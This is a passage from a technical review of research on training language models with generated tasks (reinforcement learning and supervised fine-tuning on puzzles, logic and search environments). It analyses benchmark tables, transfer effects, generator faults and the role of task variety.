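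*LoongRL* uses reinforcement learning to train models on generated long-prompt tasks. In each task, the model must follow a chain to find the real question, then retrieve the facts needed to answer it. Accuracy on long multi-hop questions rose by 23.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But the tasks practise retrieval and reasoning together, so it is unclear which of the two improved.

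The arithmetic results are the best evidence against this objection. GSM-Infinite prompts were at most about a third as long as PhantomWiki's, and the problems contained no distracting facts. Practice at finding one article among 25 therefore can't explain why Qwen3-0.6B gained 0.12 on HotpotQA after training on GSM-Infinite. It could still explain much of the extra gain from PhantomWiki.

MuSiQue's sub-questions would allow a more direct test. A researcher could ask a model each sub-question separately, with the same documents in the prompt, and select the cases where it answers all of them correctly. If training raised the model's success on the combined question in those cases, it would have improved composition. If training mainly raised success on the separate sub-questions, it would have improved reading comprehension.

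### When the model has to search

In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) took the documents out of the prompt. The model received only the question, wrote search queries, and got back the three best-matching documents for each query. The models trained on roughly 55,000 questions about a world of 1,000 invented people, with chains of up to seven hops. For comparison, other copies trained on 55,000 real questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of questions answered from Wikipedia.

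Both kinds of training teach the same tags for searching and answering, so comparing them largely controls for format. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, from one training run of each kind. For the trained models, the standard errors are about 2 points on most benchmarks and 1.4 on FRAMES, a harder benchmark whose questions take 2 to 15 hops.

| Test | 3B, before | 3B, fictional | 3B, real | 7B, before | 7B, fictional | 7B, real |
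|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their gains over the untrained versions are large but hard to interpret, because the untrained versions had never practised using the search tags and the study has no run that trained only the format. Comparing training on questions about fictional people with training on real questions is more informative. Models trained on real questions did better on the three older benchmarks, while those trained on fictional ones did clearly better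 on FRAMES and on SynthWorlds with invented names.

Kabra and colleagues attribute this to the age of the tests, because the real training questions rely on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and the newer benchmarks do not. But the two SynthWorlds tests are equally new and contain the same questions about the same network of facts, with only the names changed. With real names, the two kinds of training differ by about one standard error or less. The advantage of fictional training therefore comes from the invented names. A model trained on invented people can't answer from memory, so it learns to rely on what it finds, which is useful but isn't composition. On FRAMES, practice with longer chains could also have helped.

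The benefit varied between models. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher with real names than with invented ones. Fictional training removed this gap, while real training widened it to about 11 points. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the gap was 7 points before fictional training and 8 after. The Qwen models also learned to search more often when a question needed more hops, but Phi-4-mini did not, although its scores rose on all six tests.

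The skill also looks fairly specific. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% both before and after fictional training.

The strongest evidence that the models learn to work through questions in steps comes from varying the training questions. In one version, every question was a simple chain of relations. In another, half of the questions also described people in the chain by two or three details, such as a hobby or a date of birth. If a detail is rare, searching for the whole question often finds the right article immediately, so the model can earn the reward without breaking the question down.

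Models trained on the version with extra details transferred less well to real questions. They usually began by searching for the whole question. On the *Valotte* question, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way searched for the full question or a close paraphrase six times and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", one of Lennon's own songs. The model trained on simple chains looked up the performer first, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him, and answered correctly.

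Both models had trained on the same invented people with the same tags, so neither format nor familiarity with the documents explains the difference. During training, one had learned to break questions into steps, while the other had learned a shortcut that avoided this. This supports the view that answering questions in steps is a real skill, at least when the model has to search. In the earlier study, where every document was already in the prompt, composition remains a plausible explanation, but the tests do not distinguish it from better reading.

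## Four task collections compared under supervised training

Supervised training on generated tasks has had mixed results. Training a small model to imitate GSM-Infinite's terse solutions taught it arithmetic but transferred poorly, while training on a stronger model's puzzle solutions raised olympiad scores. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, August 2026) compared four collections of generated tasks under the same supervised training, mostly on answers without worked solutions. In the largest model tested, only the paper's own collection raised every reasoning score.

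### Logic proofs and warm-up sequences

Supervised training on generated logic predates the puzzle experiments of 2025. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) built 100,000 deduction problems. Each problem lists facts and a hypothesis, and the model learns to write the logical steps followed by a verdict (proved, disproved or unknown). The generator fills its formulas with random words, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. It also adds near misses. For example, the facts may supply only one of the two conditions a rule needs, and the model must learn not to draw the conclusion.

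One pass through this corpus raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 31 benchmarks from 47.9% to 52.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 60.0% to 64.4%.

| Type of test | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics | 39.6% | 43.2% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Code | 35.4% | 38.0% | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Common sense and science | 60.7% | 61.5% | 67.7% | 68.5% |

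The gains were largest on logic and smallest on common sense and science. Most prompts contained five worked examples, which showed the models the expected answer format. The same amount of training on PARARULE-Plus, an older corpus with only two deduction rules and at most 100 content words, raised the 8B model's average by 0.2 points. Simply doing more training on logic problems, regardless of their type, therefore can't explain the gains.

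These gains depended on Recall Adam, an optimizer that penalises moving parameters far from their original values. When Morishita and colleagues trained the 8B model on PARARULE-Plus without it, the average fell from 47.9% to 43.5%. They suspect that made-up facts displaced real ones, but the score on the knowledge exam MMLU barely changed (65.3% to 64.9%), while BBH with written reasoning and no worked examples fell from 36.5% to 6.3%. The model seems to have kept its factual knowledge but lost its tendency to work through a question and present the answer.

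*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) moved generated data to the start of training, as a warm-up before the model reads any ordinary text. The sequences are more abstract than puzzles. The model might reverse a string of random symbols, remove its duplicates, or continue a series of balanced brackets. After a warm-up on brackets, small models' accuracy at retrieving one item from a list of 30 pairs rose from about 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols within the warm-up sequences removed the benefits, so the structure of the sequences mattered.

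Jiang and colleagues found that larger models warmed up on about 2 million generated tokens reached the usual prediction loss with 55% of the web text or 67% of the code. The benefit persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Warm-up is very different from fine-tuning on generated data because the model has nothing to forget yet.

### Four collections, one training recipe

In the first paper on the Reasoning Core collection, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) mixed generated problems into the training data of models with 56 and 68 million parameters. The models assigned higher probability to the correct answers on 15 reasoning tests. But the researchers added the problems without removing any ordinary text, so the models given the problems also trained for longer.

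The August study removed this difference by replacing ordinary text instead of adding to it. Sileo and colleagues trained four pretrained models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on an equal blend of web pages and Dolci, a public set of instructions and conversations. In the comparison runs, one of four collections took the place of 20% of the tokens:

- Reasoning Core, with 50 generators for tasks such as querying tables, following objects through swaps, planning in invented settings and completing formal proofs;
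- Reasoning Gym;
- SynLogic;
- a reimplementation of most of Jiang and colleagues' warm-up tasks.

Everything else stayed the same, including the number of updates and the order of the data for each seed. Each update used eight sequences of 1,024 tokens, so even the longest runs covered only about 20 million tokens, of which 4 million came from the generated tasks.

The table gives the results for SmolLM3-3B-Base after 2,400 updates, as means and standard deviations over five seeds. DROP contains questions about paragraphs, and answering them requires counting, adding or comparing. LogiQA contains logic exam questions. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions and is unrelated to the grid puzzles also called ARC. The BBH column covers only the benchmark's algorithmic tasks, and the last column covers the 47 MMLU subjects outside mathematics, formal logic and computer science.

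| Training data | DROP (F1) | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH, algorithmic | MMLU, 47 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 33.1 ± 1.0 | 46.8 ± 0.6 | 50.7 ± 0.3 | 43.6 ± 1.1 | 42.9 ± 0.2 |
| + Reasoning Core | 41.7 ± 0.8 | 47.8 ± 0.7 | 51.3 ± 0.5 | 45.3 ± 1.1 | 43.6 ± 0.5 |
| + Reasoning Gym | 39.2 ± 2.4 | 46.7 ± 1.1 | 51.1 ± 0.2 | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| + SynLogic | 32.5 ± 0.4 | 47.1 ± 0.5 | 49.7 ± 0.5 | 41.6 ± 0.9 | 42.9 ± 0.2 |
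| + Warm-up tasks | 31.3 ± 0.5 | 47.7 ± 0.4 | 49.1 ± 0.3 | 42.3 ± 0.9 | 42.1 ± 0.3 |

For two means over five seeds with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{5}}.$$

Reasoning Core's gain of 8.6 points on DROP is about 15 standard errors. Its gain of 1.7 points on BBH is 2.4 standard errors, and its gains on LogiQA and ARC-Challenge are about as certain. With this many comparisons, those three gains are suggestive but not conclusive. Reasoning Gym's loss of 2.9 points on BBH and SynLogic's loss of 2.0 are each about three standard errors. The standard errors account for variation between training runs but not for chance in which test questions were chosen.

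The one large gain, on DROP, could come from greater skill, shorter answers or both. DROP's F1 score penalises extra words, and Reasoning Core trains models to give compact answers. Sileo and colleagues argue that a general drift towards short answers would have made the long replies in Dolci less probable, which did not happen. But a model can learn to answer short questions briefly and still write long replies in conversation. Reasoning Core also contains counting problems and table queries, which give practice in the operations that DROP requires. Training on the same prompts with wrong answers in the same format would help to separate these causes.

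Supervised training on bare answers from SynLogic lowered the algorithmic BBH score by 2 points. This is the most surprising result, because some of SynLogic's task types came from BBH, and RLVR on the collection had raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the full benchmark by 21 points. The two experiments used different models, task mixtures and doses, but resemblance between training and test tasks is evidently not enough to produce a gain.

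The comparison also favours Reasoning Core. Sileo and colleagues developed its tasks using short supervised runs on two of the four models, and shaped the answers to suit supervised training. Reasoning Gym and SynLogic contain tasks designed for reinforcement learning, where a model can reason before it answers and a checker can accept any valid solution. The warm-up tasks were even further from their intended use, since Jiang and colleagues gave them to untrained models and in far smaller proportions.

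### Measuring small models by likelihood

The smaller models scored near zero or near chance on most tests, so accuracy could hardly register an improvement. Sileo and colleagues instead measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each correct answer, which falls as the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The benefit of adding a collection is the percentage reduction in NLL:

$$\Delta = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{NLL with the collection}}{\text{NLL with ordinary text only}}\right).$$

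Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.30 after training with puzzles. The NLL falls about 13%, from 1.39 to 1.20, even if the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability both times.

By this measure, every collection helped in at least some settings. But likelihood can improve while accuracy falls. In the 3B model, SynLogic improved the likelihood of the BBH answers by 2.8% and the warm-up tasks improved it by 2.0%, although both lowered accuracy.

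A two-question test shows how this can happen. On a hard question, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.04, still too low for the model to choose it. On an easier yes-or-no question, it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so the model switches to the wrong answer. The total NLL improves by 23%, while accuracy drops from one out of two to zero. The likelihood gains in the smaller models may therefore reflect correct answers becoming less improbable, without the models getting more questions right.

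Short runs were also a poor guide to longer ones. In OLMo-1B, the rankings of the four collections after 300 and 1,200 updates agreed on only three of the six pairs, the number expected by chance.

### Tasks that helped and tasks that hurt

Sileo and colleagues tested which tasks were useful by training models on one task at a time, mixed with ordinary text, for 300 updates. The 360-million-parameter model mastered six of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks (a reward of at least 0.90) and learned almost nothing on 45 (a reward of at most 0.05).

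Tasks that the model had partly learned transferred best to the reasoning tests. They beat the mastered tasks by about half a standard deviation, though the 95% interval extends down to about zero. Sileo and colleagues suggest that a model can master a task by learning a narrow set of answers that help little on other tasks. The result fits the practice of training on problems that the model solves only some of the time, but the evidence is modest. The correlation between a task's final reward and its benefit on BBH was only 0.23.

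Many grid and board tasks did harm. They often pair a long description with a one-word decision or require the model to write out a complete grid. Length explained most of their apparent harm to the model's prediction of ordinary web text, but little of their harm to BBH performance. Sudoku and futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells, remained weak after adjustment for length. This result applies to training on bare solutions, not on long written solutions like those that helped Maniparambil and colleagues' model.

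A task's usefulness also depended on the model. For each pair of models, the table shows how often the more useful of two tasks was the same for both. Chance would give 50%.

| Models compared | Reasoning Core | Reasoning Gym | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| SmolLM2-135M and OLMo-1B | 67% | 72% | 35% |
| SmolLM2-360M and OLMo-1B | 69% | 70% | 34% |

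Within the SmolLM2 family, a low-compute test on the smaller model predicted the larger model's task ranking well. Agreement between families was much weaker, and on 18 SynLogic tasks the rankings were closer to opposite. When Sileo and colleagues used OLMo-1B's results to pick the 50 best Reasoning Gym tasks for the 3B model, LogiQA improved, but most other measures were worse than with the full collection. There may be no single list of puzzles that improves reasoning in every model.

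### Short answers and transcripts of algorithms

For tasks such as parsing and finding the shortest path through a graph, Sileo and colleagues also tried step-by-step targets. In the path task, the compact target is just the route. The step-by-step target records how a standard search algorithm finds it, including each place visited, each updated distance and each choice of predecessor. Although every step was correct, the models trained on step-by-step targets did worse on the BBH tasks set aside for development and at predicting ordinary web text. Shortening these targets or matching the training budgets did not change the result.

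Sileo and colleagues suggest that recognising the overall shape of a problem transfers better than reproducing a solver's step-by-step record. Part of the BBH result may come from how it was measured. The test records the probability of the correct answer immediately after the question, where a model that has learned to write a transcript first will assign more probability to other text. This doesn't affect the web text result, so the transcripts probably did some real harm. The earlier Reasoning Core experiment included solver traces in half of its examples, where available, and still found gains. But it had no version without traces, so the traces may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

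Morishita and colleagues' models learned to imitate formal proofs and improved on benchmarks, so transfer can occur when the training data contains correct reasoning. The ScaleLogic model also learned to imitate correct proofs, but its benchmark average fell by half. Morishita and colleagues limited how much training changed the parameters and included worked examples in the test prompts. Either choice could explain the different results.

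### Faults in the generators

A puzzle-generating program can print a puzzle slightly different from the one it generated and store an answer that matches neither. To find such faults, Sileo and colleagues had language models review the code and sample problems, then checked each suspected fault themselves. Counting only faults that occur under the default settings, they confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators.

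One Reasoning Gym task asks whether a simulation will halt, with the answer "True" or "False". The checker converts both the model's answer and the stored answer into truth values, but the programming language treats any non-empty text as true, so every answer except a blank one gets full marks. Another task labels some invalid syllogisms as valid.

A third task, on family relationships, reverses some in-law relations, so a daughter-in-law can become a mother-in-law. Kabra and colleagues used this task as one of their four training sources. If their version had the same fault, some of their training answers may have been wrong.

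In SynLogic's futoshiki task, the generator fills a grid with numbers and then picks each inequality sign at random, regardless of the numbers. With four signs, the stored solution satisfies all of them only one time in 16. Supervised training on these solutions teaches a model to ignore the signs. In the stored solution to the smallest version of a star-placement puzzle, two stars touch diagonally, which the rules forbid.

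Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit did not compare the collections fairly. They had corrected Reasoning Core repeatedly during its development, whereas they audited the other collections afterwards, and the audit was neither independent nor blind. The audit shows that faults are common enough to matter, but not which collection is the most reliable. Retraining on Reasoning Gym and SynLogic without the faulty tasks would show how much of Reasoning Core's advantage comes from cleaner data.

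### Does supervised training damage other abilities?

Sileo and colleagues also compared Reasoning Core and Reasoning Gym under RLVR, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The Reasoning Core model scored much higher, with 38.6% against 23.1% on the algorithmic part of BBH and 62.5% against 43.2% on MMLU. But there was only one run per collection, and the Reasoning Gym model's MMLU score ended lower than it started, which suggests that this run went wrong. Sileo and colleagues conclude only that Reasoning Core can be used for RLVR. The results also don't show whether RLVR is better than supervised training, because the two experiments used different models.

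Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested that question directly on mathematics. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 problems. One version learned by RLVR, and the other two imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, one with its thinking mode on and the other with it off. The table gives averages over four tests of each type, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the paper's printed averages don't match them.

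| Type of test | Before | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 44.1% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, instructions and factual judgement | 45.7% | 21.1% | 29.0% | 53.2% |

Both kinds of training improved reasoning outside mathematics. In the last row, however, SFT on long solutions cut the average by more than half, while RLVR raised it. Huan and colleagues attribute this difference to how much further the SFT models' internal activity and word choices drifted from the base model's.

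Some of the loss seems to come from responses that lack a usable answer. On HaluEval, where the model judges whether a text contains invented facts, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so the grader must have failed to find an answer in nearly every response. When Huan and colleagues asked the SFT model for a resignation email, its output was full of words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which are typical of model reasoning on mathematics problems.

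The paper's survey of existing models found the same pattern. All nine SFT models did worse on the non-reasoning tests after training, while five of six RLVR models did better. But seven of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned versions, which had conversational skills to lose, and all six RLVR models started from pretrained ones, which had more room to improve. The controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base is better evidence because all its versions started from the same model.

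### Training time and the number of solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer by training the same base model for one pass over 20,480 mathematics solutions, then continued for eight passes. Scores on code, science and instruction-following typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting points. Answers grew very long as scores fell, then shortened as scores recovered. Huan and colleagues had trained for only 1.5 passes over their data, so they may have stopped before their model's scores could recover.

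Ren and colleagues also trained on solutions to the number game Countdown. Qwen3-32B wrote these solutions, with all its false starts and checks.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics, long reasoning | Mathematics, final solution only | Countdown, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
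| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 61.3% |

Long solutions to Countdown, a number game, raised the mathematics scores far more than short solutions to real mathematics problems did. As with the grid puzzles, the teacher's way of working through a problem is probably what transferred. This transfer required a capable student model. The same Countdown data raised InternLM2.5-20B's MATH-500 score by less than a point, and mathematics solutions with long reasoning did little for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

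Training on the long solutions also made models comply with harmful requests much more often, an effect that reasoning benchmarks don't measure. The models tended to write justifications such as "for educational purposes" and then give the dangerous details. Training on the same mathematics without the long reasoning increased compliance much less.

SFT and RLVR also differ in how many solutions a model learns from, since SFT often uses only one per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same number. Qwen2.5-7B transferred less well after SFT on one correct solution per problem than after RLVR. After SFT on 138,000 solutions, as many as RLVR had sampled and many of them wrong, it did about as well as after RLVR on 12 tests outside mathematics.

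However, the most useful solutions came from the model Hou and colleagues had already trained with RLVR, so SFT partly trained models to copy what reinforcement learning had found. Format also affected their comparison. One SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below the score expected from random guessing.

### How the results fit together

The Reasoning Core and Huan experiments differ most in what they mixed with the reasoning data. Sileo and colleagues kept 80% of the training tokens as ordinary text and instructions, so their models kept training on conversation and general language, while Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics alone. Morishita and colleagues also used no ordinary text, but their optimizer held the parameters close to their old values. Sileo's and Morishita's studies, the two that preserved general abilities, therefore both limited how far the models drifted.

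The studies also define harm differently. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model with the model before training. Sileo and colleagues compared it with a copy trained on ordinary text for the same number of updates. If that text weakened some ability, it would do so in both copies, and the comparison would show no harm.

The form of the training targets also affects which tests improve. A model trained on bare answers will do well on tests that expect them, while one trained on long solutions may fail the same tests if the grader can't find its answer. But bare answers can't teach a model to explore alternatives on a hard problem. The two kinds of training should therefore help most on different tests, and here compact answers helped most on DROP and long solutions helped most on competition mathematics.

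The match between student and teacher may explain some of the remaining differences. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model. Forgetting also remains common in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 points. Supervised training on generated tasks can avoid such losses, but none of these studies tested which safeguard is responsible. Comparing copies of one model trained on Reasoning Core with the ordinary text, without it, and by RLVR on the same problems would separate the effect of the ordinary text from that of the training method.

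## One environment against many: does variety widen transfer?

When Sileo and colleagues cut a collection down to the 50 tasks that looked most useful, results got worse on most of their measures. Wong and colleagues' model trained on seven puzzle games had a higher average score than any of their single-game models. These results fit the common claim that a model trained on one task can rely on tricks that work only on that task, while a model trained on hundreds has to learn methods that work on all of them.

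In this research, an *environment* is a task generator together with its checker. A large collection of environments offers variety, but it may also supply more problems in total, and it is more likely to contain a task that resembles the benchmark. A fair test of variety has to hold the number of problems fixed and account for this resemblance.

### Difficulty that follows the model

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 hand-written environments, including sorting, Sudoku, integration and many problems from programming contests. A contestant would write a program to solve these contest problems, but the model has to work out the answers without running any code.

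Each environment has numbered difficulty levels with no upper limit. In the sorting environment, level 0 has about three numbers to sort and level 20 has about 20. The training program adjusts the levels separately for each environment:

1. It starts with level 0 only.
2. For each new problem, it picks a level at random from the current range.
3. It counts the model's attempts at the highest level in the range, and how many are correct.
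4. After at least 128 attempts (16 at each of eight problems), it checks the success rate. If the rate is 90% or more, it adds the next level. It then resets the counts.
5. When the range would exceed four levels, it drops the easiest.

A model that gets 116 of 128 attempts right therefore moves up, and one that gets 115 right stays where it is.

Adjusting the difficulty keeps problems in the range where the model sometimes succeeds. Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. A range of 0 to 100 wasted most of the training on problems that were far too hard, since a list at level 50 has about 350 numbers. The range of 0 to 20 was a fairer comparison because it matched the levels in the test, and adaptive training did about as well as that range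 or better.

Nobody could set suitable difficulty ranges by hand for hundreds of environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level the models had reached varied from 0 to 12 depending on the environment.

### From one environment to 256

To test the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments and trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. The single environment was multiplication. The collection of four added division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm, and the collection of 16 added tasks such as finding shortest paths. For all four models, accuracy on 2,500 problems from the 50 unseen environments rose with each larger collection.

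The total amount of data can't explain this, because the training set-up was the same each time and one environment can generate unlimited problems. A 400-step run uses 51,200 problems. With one environment, they are all multiplication problems, while with 256, each environment supplies about 200.

Resemblance between the unseen tasks and the collection of 256 is harder to rule out. The unseen tasks include a version of the number game Countdown, finding a minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network) and finding one graph inside another. The collection contains another version of Countdown, at least five other spanning-tree tasks and a task on matching two graphs.

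A rough calculation shows how quickly such overlap grows. Suppose each unseen task has exactly one close relative among the other 350 environments, and the training environments are drawn at random from those 350.

| Training environments | Average problems from each in 400 steps | Chance that a task's relative is included | Unseen tasks with a relative in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 0.3% | 0.1 of 50 |
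| 4 | 12,800 | 1.1% | 0.6 of 50 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 4.6% | 2.3 of 50 |
| 256 | 200 | 73% | 36.6 of 50 |

Under these assumptions, close relatives could account for much of the improvement from 16 to 256 environments but little of the improvement from 1 to 16. The gain from 1 to 16 is therefore better evidence for variety, but multiplication is a weak choice of single environment because it involves no search or elimination of cases. A single richer task can transfer fairly well, as 3-SAT did in the ScaleLogic experiments. Repeating the comparison with several other single environments would show how much of the early gain came from moving beyond arithmetic.

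### Benchmark gains from 400 environments

Zeng and colleagues then trained on all 400 environments and tested on six established benchmarks: two years of the AIME, OlympiadBench, OMEGA, LiveCodeBench and BBEH. They started from the second version of ProRL, which had already been trained for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving.

About 1,100 further hours of training on the 400 environments raised the model's average by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49. The new environments clearly helped more, but they supplied fresh problems, whereas the model had already exhausted the original ones. A large supply of new problems of far fewer types might also have helped. The two AIME benchmarks, which have 60 problems in total, make up a third of the average.

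In a second comparison, the alternative also used fresh data. The model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had learned to reason by imitation and had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the 400 environments raised its average score about two points higher than training for the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The environments led to better results on programming and BBEH, as one might expect when the alternative was only mathematics, but also on OlympiadBench and OMEGA, which test mathematics. The two were about equal on the AIME.

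That is a good result for generated tasks, which don't need to look like competition problems to be useful. It is weaker evidence about variety, because the 400 environments also had adaptive difficulty and the mathematics collection did not. Many of the environments are also mathematical, with tasks on integrals, polynomials and greatest common divisors. Training on 16 of the environments with the same adaptive difficulty, then testing on the same benchmarks, would have isolated the contribution of the other 384.

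### More environments or more problems from each?

Writing 400 environments by hand takes a lot of expert work, so *ReSyn* uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write them. Given about 100 topics, such as "stable matching" or "date calculation", the model wrote eight environments for each. It then reviewed the code and the questions, revised faulty environments and discarded those that still failed. A last filter kept only the 418 environments whose problems became harder for Claude as the difficulty setting rose.

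The ReSyn team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these environments.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BBEH | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The BBH gain shrinks to 4.8 points when measured against the untrained model's best score, 70.4%, which it reached with three worked examples in the prompt. On BBEH, always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%, and the trained model beats that by little more than a point. Its BBEH gains were spread over several tasks, however. It did significantly better than the untrained model on 6 of the 23 tasks and significantly worse on one.

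The team's test of variety is cleaner than most because it kept the total at about 16,000 problems and changed only the number of environments they came from. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of overlap. It gives the chance that a random selection of environments includes at least one from a given topic, assuming four surviving environments per topic.

| Environments | Problems from each | BBH score | Chance that a given topic is included |
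|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% | 22% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% | 67% |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% | over 99% |

Training on 400 environments gave the highest score, by at least four points, and the total amount of data can't be the reason. But the scores don't rise steadily with the number of environments, since 100 did slightly worse than 25. With only one random selection at each size, the choice of environments could move a score by a few points either way.

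Overlap with BBH could also explain the full collection's advantage. The team chose many of the topics by showing Claude one problem from each BBH task and asking for keywords. The resulting list includes Boolean evaluation, date calculation and parentheses matching, all of which BBH tests. A model trained on 400 environments would have practised nearly every topic, while one trained on 25 would have missed most of them. A benchmark that wasn't used to choose the topics would be a better test, but the team did not report GSM8K or AIME scores for the smaller selections.

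Variety also helps less when the answers are unreliable. In another comparison, Claude solved each problem in words, and the training program rewarded the model for matching Claude's answer. The BBH score rose to 68.8%, compared with about 75% when code checked or computed the answers. On BBEH, all these versions scored between 14.2% and 14.6%.

### Two games and a mathematics test

Three studies have trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on visual puzzles and games. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from *Logic-RL*, trained the model on two games, with 36,000 examples of each. In Snake, the model sees a board with two snakes and some apples and names the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two pictures of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

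| Tests | Before | Snake | Rotation | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 55.0% | 57.9% | 57.1% |
| Arithmetic about 3D scenes | 54.9% | 82.6% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| University subjects | 45.7% | 46.2% | 45.9% | 47.7% |

Training on both games gave the best results in mathematics and university subjects, while Rotation alone was best for geometry and Snake alone for 3D scenes. The 1.2-point gain in mathematics is little more than one standard error. If the combined model used both sets of examples in full, it also had twice as much training data. Increasing the Snake data from 16,000 to 36,000 examples raised the mathematics score by 0.5 points without adding a new game.

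A single game was therefore enough for most of the gain. Training with random labels barely changed the scores, so the model needed correct rewards to improve. But the prompts for Snake contained mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as working out the distance to the nearest apple by counting horizontal and vertical steps. When Xie and colleagues removed the advice, the gain in mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3 and the gain in geometry fell by about half, so some of the transfer from games to mathematics came from the advice.

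The pattern of gains also suggests that a game helps most with questions that resemble it. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, while Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. This is a reason to expect a mixture of games to help with more kinds of question, but that could happen because each game teaches its own skill, without the model learning one general method.

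### Three puzzles that did not help one another

In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of puzzle from ordinary photographs. In Jigsaw, the model puts shuffled tiles back in place; in PatchFit, it picks the piece that fills a hole; and in Rotation, it says how far a picture has been turned. They trained a separate model on each puzzle and another on all three, then tested every model on each puzzle and on nine outside benchmarks of mathematics and visual understanding.

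| Trained on | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 | 67.8 |
| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| All three | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 | 67.0 |

Training on a single puzzle never clearly improved the score on either of the other two. Jigsaw training cut the Rotation score by 19 points, which is about nine standard errors on 1,000 test images. Training on the mixture improved all three scores, but the mixture included all three puzzles, so this doesn't show that the model would do better on a fourth.

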